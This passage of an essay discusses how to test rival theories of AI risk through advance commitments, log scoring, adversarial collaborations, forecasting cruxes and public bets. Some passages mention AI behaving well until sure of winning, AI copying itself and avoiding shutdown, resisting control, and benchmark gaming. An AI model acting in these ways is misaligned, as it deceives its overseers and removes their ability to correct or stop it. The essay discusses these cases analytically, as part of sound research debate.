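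Their better argument compares the theory with a rival. They say the bad behaviours on the list are all recognizably human, and so fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. When the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", it was imitating a real person. The defender asks for this kind of comparison, and it counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, but only modestly, because an AI with alien goals that learned from human writing might also misbehave in human ways.

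The theory is falsifiable in principle, because it would be wrong if somebody built superintelligence with today's methods and people went on living. But nobody can check this until such an AI exists, so no evidence before then can contradict the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about strong AGI is similar, except that it has a date. By contrast, no future event would contradict the claim that AI has its effects through deployment.

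A view that doesn't yet rule out any observation may still be true, and people may have to act on it before they can test it. But its record gives them no reason to believe it, so they have to judge its probability from the arguments behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only alter genes, which hold none of what a person learns in life, while training directly adjusts every connection in an AI. They think training is more like raising a child, where the result is fairly predictable.

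The two sides could get evidence before superintelligence arrives. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would have good support if AIs in that stage misbehaved more as it became easier to get away with it, and Barnett and colleagues' view would if misbehaviour kept falling as developers found and fixed problems.

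Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a clever AI would behave well until it was sure of winning. They would then have to say which AIs are too simple to plan that far ahead. Without such a limit, they could use the same assumption to explain away good behaviour by every AI short of superintelligence.

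## Committing to assumptions before the evidence arrives

A forecaster who explains a result only after seeing it can pick whichever assumption fits. To prevent this, each side can write down its core claim and auxiliary assumptions before the result arrives, give each a probability, and say what it will conclude from each possible outcome. If both sides expect the same result, they learn early that it can't settle their argument.

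### What vagueness costs

Suppose a company randomly gives half of its office teams AI tools and compares the two halves' output per worker after a year. Ruth, an invented forecaster, is 90% confident in her core claim that AI can do much of these teams' work. Her auxiliary hypothesis is that most teams will reorganize their work around the tools, and to keep the arithmetic short she treats this as certain. Before the trial, she writes down these invented numbers:

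| Outcome | Probability if AI can do much of the work | Probability if it can't | Ruth's forecast | Her confidence in the core claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 66% | 2% | 60% | Over 99% |
| Small gain | 29% | 43% | 30% | 86% |
| No clear gain | 5% | 55% | 10% | 45% |

Her forecast averages the two columns before it, giving the first nine times the weight of the second. The last column, which follows from Bayes' rule, shows that she must halve her confidence if the tools bring no clear gain. If the company's records show that few teams reorganized, she will admit she was wrong about adoption, but her forecast will still count.

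Owen shares Ruth's core claim but won't say in advance whether the teams will reorganize. If they do, he accepts her forecast. If they don't, he expects a large gain with 10% probability, a small gain with 30% and no clear gain with 60%. Afterwards he adopts whichever assumption made the result more likely. Depending on the result, he will therefore say he gave 60% to a large gain, 30% to a small gain or 60% to no clear gain. These figures add up to 150%, but a forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100%, so a fair judge divides each by 1.5 to get 40%, 20% and 40%.

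A logarithmic rule scores each forecaster on *p*, the probability they gave to what happened:

score = log₂(p)

Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. A lead of one point means a forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability their rival did, which doubles the odds in favour of their view.

| Outcome | Ruth's score | Owen's score if he can choose afterwards | Owen's score after the correction |
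|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | −0.74 | −0.74 | −1.32 |
| Small gain | −1.74 | −1.74 | −2.32 |
| No clear gain | −3.32 | −0.74 | −1.32 |

Without the correction, Owen can never do worse than Ruth. The correction lowers his score by 0.58 points whatever happens. If Ruth's probabilities are right, she beats him by an average of 0.33 points per trial, and after ten such trials the odds should favour her by nearly ten to one. If the teams are slow to reorganize, Owen beats her by about a point per trial, but he loses by 0.33 points to anyone who committed to slow adoption. By staying vague he avoids a very bad score, but on average he does worse than whoever committed to the right assumption.

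### A search for decisive questions about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 on whether AI will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

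Eleven participants were worried about AI, and most of them did research on AI safety or related subjects. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and met in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

During the debate, the worried participants' median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release, not to the debate. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the gap.

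The participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the long-run risk would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated what each participant's risk estimate would have to be if it didn't happen. The table gives the median answers to five of these questions.

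| Event by 2030 | Chance, according to worried group | Chance, according to sceptics | Worried group's estimate of the risk if yes / no | Sceptics' estimate if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
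| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Answering the question about AI copying itself would narrow the disagreement most. Averaged over both possible answers, the gap between a typical pair of opponents would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Sceptics did not find theoretical arguments for the danger persuasive, but they would take a real demonstration seriously. Worried participants would relax a little if years went by without one.

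The list of mathematical problems included the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof found with AI in November 2026 appears to resolve that question early. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the other group had, so they gain a point under the logarithmic rule. But both groups had said that such a proof would hardly change their view of the risk, so neither can now claim that it shows they were right.

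The questions did so little partly because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The possible later estimates must average 0.1%. Social trust also mattered, since the most informative question due by 2030 for each group was whether respected people on its own side would change their minds.

The collaboration was small, and participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. It also concerned extinction rather than the pace of change. An economic growth rate could still help decide between the views of *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor, even if it isn't evidence about extinction.

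### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute had recruited all eleven sceptics from a tournament it held in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the answers were known. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

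That result favours the experts by 3.7 to one. Three other questions about AI benchmarks also favoured them, and multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to one. This is far too high because the results aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed all four questions, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Across all the subjects in the tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions was also not correlated with any particular view of the long-term risks. A good record of predicting next year's benchmarks is therefore little reason to trust a forecaster's view of 2100.

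The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and the public every month. For *Wave 2* (2025), the institute asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 about AI's role in science. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved about fourteen months after the survey. Spread evenly over the years, a 60% chance by 2040 would imply only about 7% for those fourteen months. The forecast was right about the event but, unless the experts expected most of the chance to come early, badly wrong about its timing.

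Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its panel has become slightly more bullish about AI. In April and May 2026, respondents rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts also predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR had already measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

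### Public bets

A bet requires people to agree in advance on what would count as losing. In early 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, then a sceptic, bet Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that no AI would be able to get As on five out of six of his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one that March. A single exam couldn't decide the bet, but Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had raised false alarms for decades and that GPT-4 was the real thing.

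In 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded a disagreement about AI without betting money on it. Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. When AI reached that standard, Yudkowsky scored at least one point more than Christiano under the logarithmic scoring rule. If AI had failed, Christiano would have come out ahead by only about 0.13 points, because both of them thought failure much more likely. Outsiders could not have learned much from either result about which man understood AI better, though they might from a long series of such forecasts.

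### Indicators the two camps have begun to track

The *AI 2027* team has done the most to put numbers on its near-term expectations. Besides grading its own scenario, it recorded forecasts for 2025 and invited others to do the same. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which opened a new round of forecasting, reports that the participants' combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one large miss among the benchmarks, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

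These forecasts meet only part of Ruth's standard. Readers can use them to check how well people predict revenue or test scores, but forecasting a score doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion about recursive self-improvement.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters what they would conclude from evidence that had not yet arrived. If AI had first outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts put the chance of a threefold speedup in AI progress at 20.5% and the superforecasters put it at 18%. Both groups also said they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many already expected it by 2027. That is a problem for *AI 2027*, which treats RE-Bench as important evidence.

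Kapoor and colleagues want to test AI agents on work similar to month-long research projects. Their new organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), launched in November 2026. Its CRUX project will regularly give agents long, messy tasks, including research, to get early warning of recursive self-improvement. In the project's only result so far, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to measure specific benefits and harms of AI, study how it disrupts labour markets, and find ways to make institutions adapt faster.

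Kapoor and Narayanan's group earlier built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a website that compares AI agents on the same benchmarks and reports what each costs to run. A sudden rise in its scores could be an early warning, but only if someone says beforehand how large a rise would count and what they would conclude from it. The leaderboard's benchmarks mostly have answers that a computer can check, while CRUX uses open-ended tasks, so CRUX is the better test of Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

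### Why commitment is hard

Many people won't commit to assumptions in advance, sometimes for good reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, declined to say what 2035 will look like. Adversarial collaborations on consciousness have had a related problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that an experiment often tests one theory directly, while rival theories need extra assumptions to predict anything about it, so their supporters have little confidence in those predictions. A test of AI research agents puts Narayanan and Kapoor in a similar position, because their theory is mainly about what happens after a company releases a product.

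People who do take part in adversarial collaborations seldom abandon their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 of these projects. About a third reported that beliefs had changed, about a quarter reported that they hadn't, and most of the others said it was complicated. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these figures may overstate how often beliefs change.

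Forecasters can also write bad questions. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, criticizes the institute for making its panel choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, with no option for "none of these". According to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its report because it had misframed a question that involved predicting other people's judgments.

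Even a well-written indicator can lose its value once people care about it. If both camps agreed to watch a particular benchmark, AI companies would have a reason to train their models to score well on it. Output per worker in a randomized trial is much harder to inflate than a test score, though it takes longer to measure.

Some rival views may give the same predictions for years before they diverge. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups were about 90% confident that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their disagreement is mostly about what happens after 2030, so earlier events can provide only a little evidence about which group is right.

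Steve Newman similarly wrote of the dispute over *AI 2027* that the rival views' predictions don't diverge until strong AGI arrives. Eli Lifland replied on Second Thoughts that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could separate the views before then. He expects plenty of evidence earlier, but thinks people will have to interpret it carefully and run experiments designed to produce more. He worries that people won't change their minds because no single result will be obvious proof. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed his sentence to say the views don't diverge "much".

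METR's November report on Anthropic supports Lifland because it changed his team's forecasts substantially before strong AGI existed. But Kapoor and colleagues kept their position, as Lifland had feared. If both camps had said in October what they would conclude from a twofold speedup, readers could now tell whether either had ignored the evidence or both had expected it.

Such a commitment needs careful wording because people imagine different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture it defying a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless glitch that technically qualifies. Both could answer honestly and later disagree about whether what happened was the event they had meant. Describing a few borderline cases in advance and naming a judge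 both sides trust would prevent some of these arguments.

AI may eventually help with this work. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another, as an open challenge for AI forecasters. If AI learns to make them well, both camps could use it to estimate what their theories imply before a result arrives, though they would still have to agree to be bound by those estimates.
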